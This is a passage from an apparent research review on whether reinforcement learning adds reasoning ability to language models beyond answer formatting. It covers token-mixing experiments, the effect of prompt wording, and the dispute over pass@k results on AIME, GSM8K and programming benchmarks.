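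However, RL does more than teach the model to write "Wait". The RL model uses the word about 5.7 times per solution and the base model 0.3 times, but forcing the base model to write it at predetermined kinds of places lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. In a sample of 38 successful solutions, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and about 12% moved text into or out of LaTeX. The benefit seems to depend on choosing the right token for that point in the argument, and no fixed rule in the study achieved this.

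This is the best evidence here that RL can add something beyond answer format, but the 4% figure understates the change. Each mixed solution contains around 250 tokens from the RL model, and each of those tokens affects the text that follows. The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice as many as the base model's. The program also has to run the RL model at every step to find where the two models differ, so this method cannot replace training.

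Anyone can add "Alright" to the start of a response without training the model. If evaluators give the starting model the best prompt they can find, its score rises to at least 13.2% and the RL gain falls from 9.3 to 6.1 points. The experiments with the opening word cover only this 4B model, whose score on these problems varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

### The dispute over pass@k

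All these studies find that RL raises a model's score when it gets one answer per problem. Researchers disagree about whether RL also lets a model solve problems that its base model couldn't. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it generally doesn't. They sampled base and RL-trained models up to hundreds of times per problem, with the same prompt and settings. The RL models led with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of samples grew. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 samples.

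A gain from better formatting can explain why a base model catches up with the trained model as k grows, but not why it overtakes it. The evaluation also used either the prompt from RL training or the benchmark's default prompt, without worked examples, which if anything should have helped the trained models. So the result is unlikely to come from measuring the base model badly.

Lucky guesses are a more serious concern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems at k = 256. A base model's answers vary more than an RL model's, so it has more chances to hit the right number by accident. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a sample should count only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By that standard, they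 argue, RL does extend what a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues anticipated that some correct answers might be guesses, so they read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, and the RL model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result on GSM8K, but six AIME problems are too few to support a conclusion. The base models also overtook the RL models on programming problems, where a guess will almost never pass every test.

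Later measurements mostly show smaller differences. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports nearly equal scores at k = 256 for the 4B base model (61.6%) and its RL version (61.4%). Yin and colleagues found that their RL models scored higher than the base model on three years of AIME problems at every k up to 32. On AIME 2026 alone, however, the base model scored 6.7 points higher than the RL model trained on mathematics at k = 32, a difference of two problems.

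The mixed solutions reached a pass@256 of 67.5% on the AIME problems, significantly higher than the RL model's. Their lead over the base model was almost as large, but its interval just includes zero. The RL model's choices therefore seem to help more than its own pass@256 suggests, perhaps because RL also makes its solutions too similar to one another. But this doesn't prove that RL created abilities the base model lacked, since the base model wrote 96% of the text.

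Supervised training on good solutions has a clearer effect at large k. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 7B distilled model stayed well above its base model at every k. Li and colleagues tested a family of OLMo models and found that RL on mathematics lowered the share of questions solved at least once in 64 samples from 74.0% to 60.7%, whereas fine-tuning on reasoning solutions raised it to 82.0%. A model trained by RL alone has to find solutions itself, without the outside examples that fine-tuning provides.

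### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from testing open models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics. The main exception is the 32B DAPO model, which showed almost no format gain in Lyu's tests. Larger models may need less help with format, but one model isn't enough to establish that. Outsiders can't run the same comparisons on the leading commercial models, because they don't have the weights from before and after RL.
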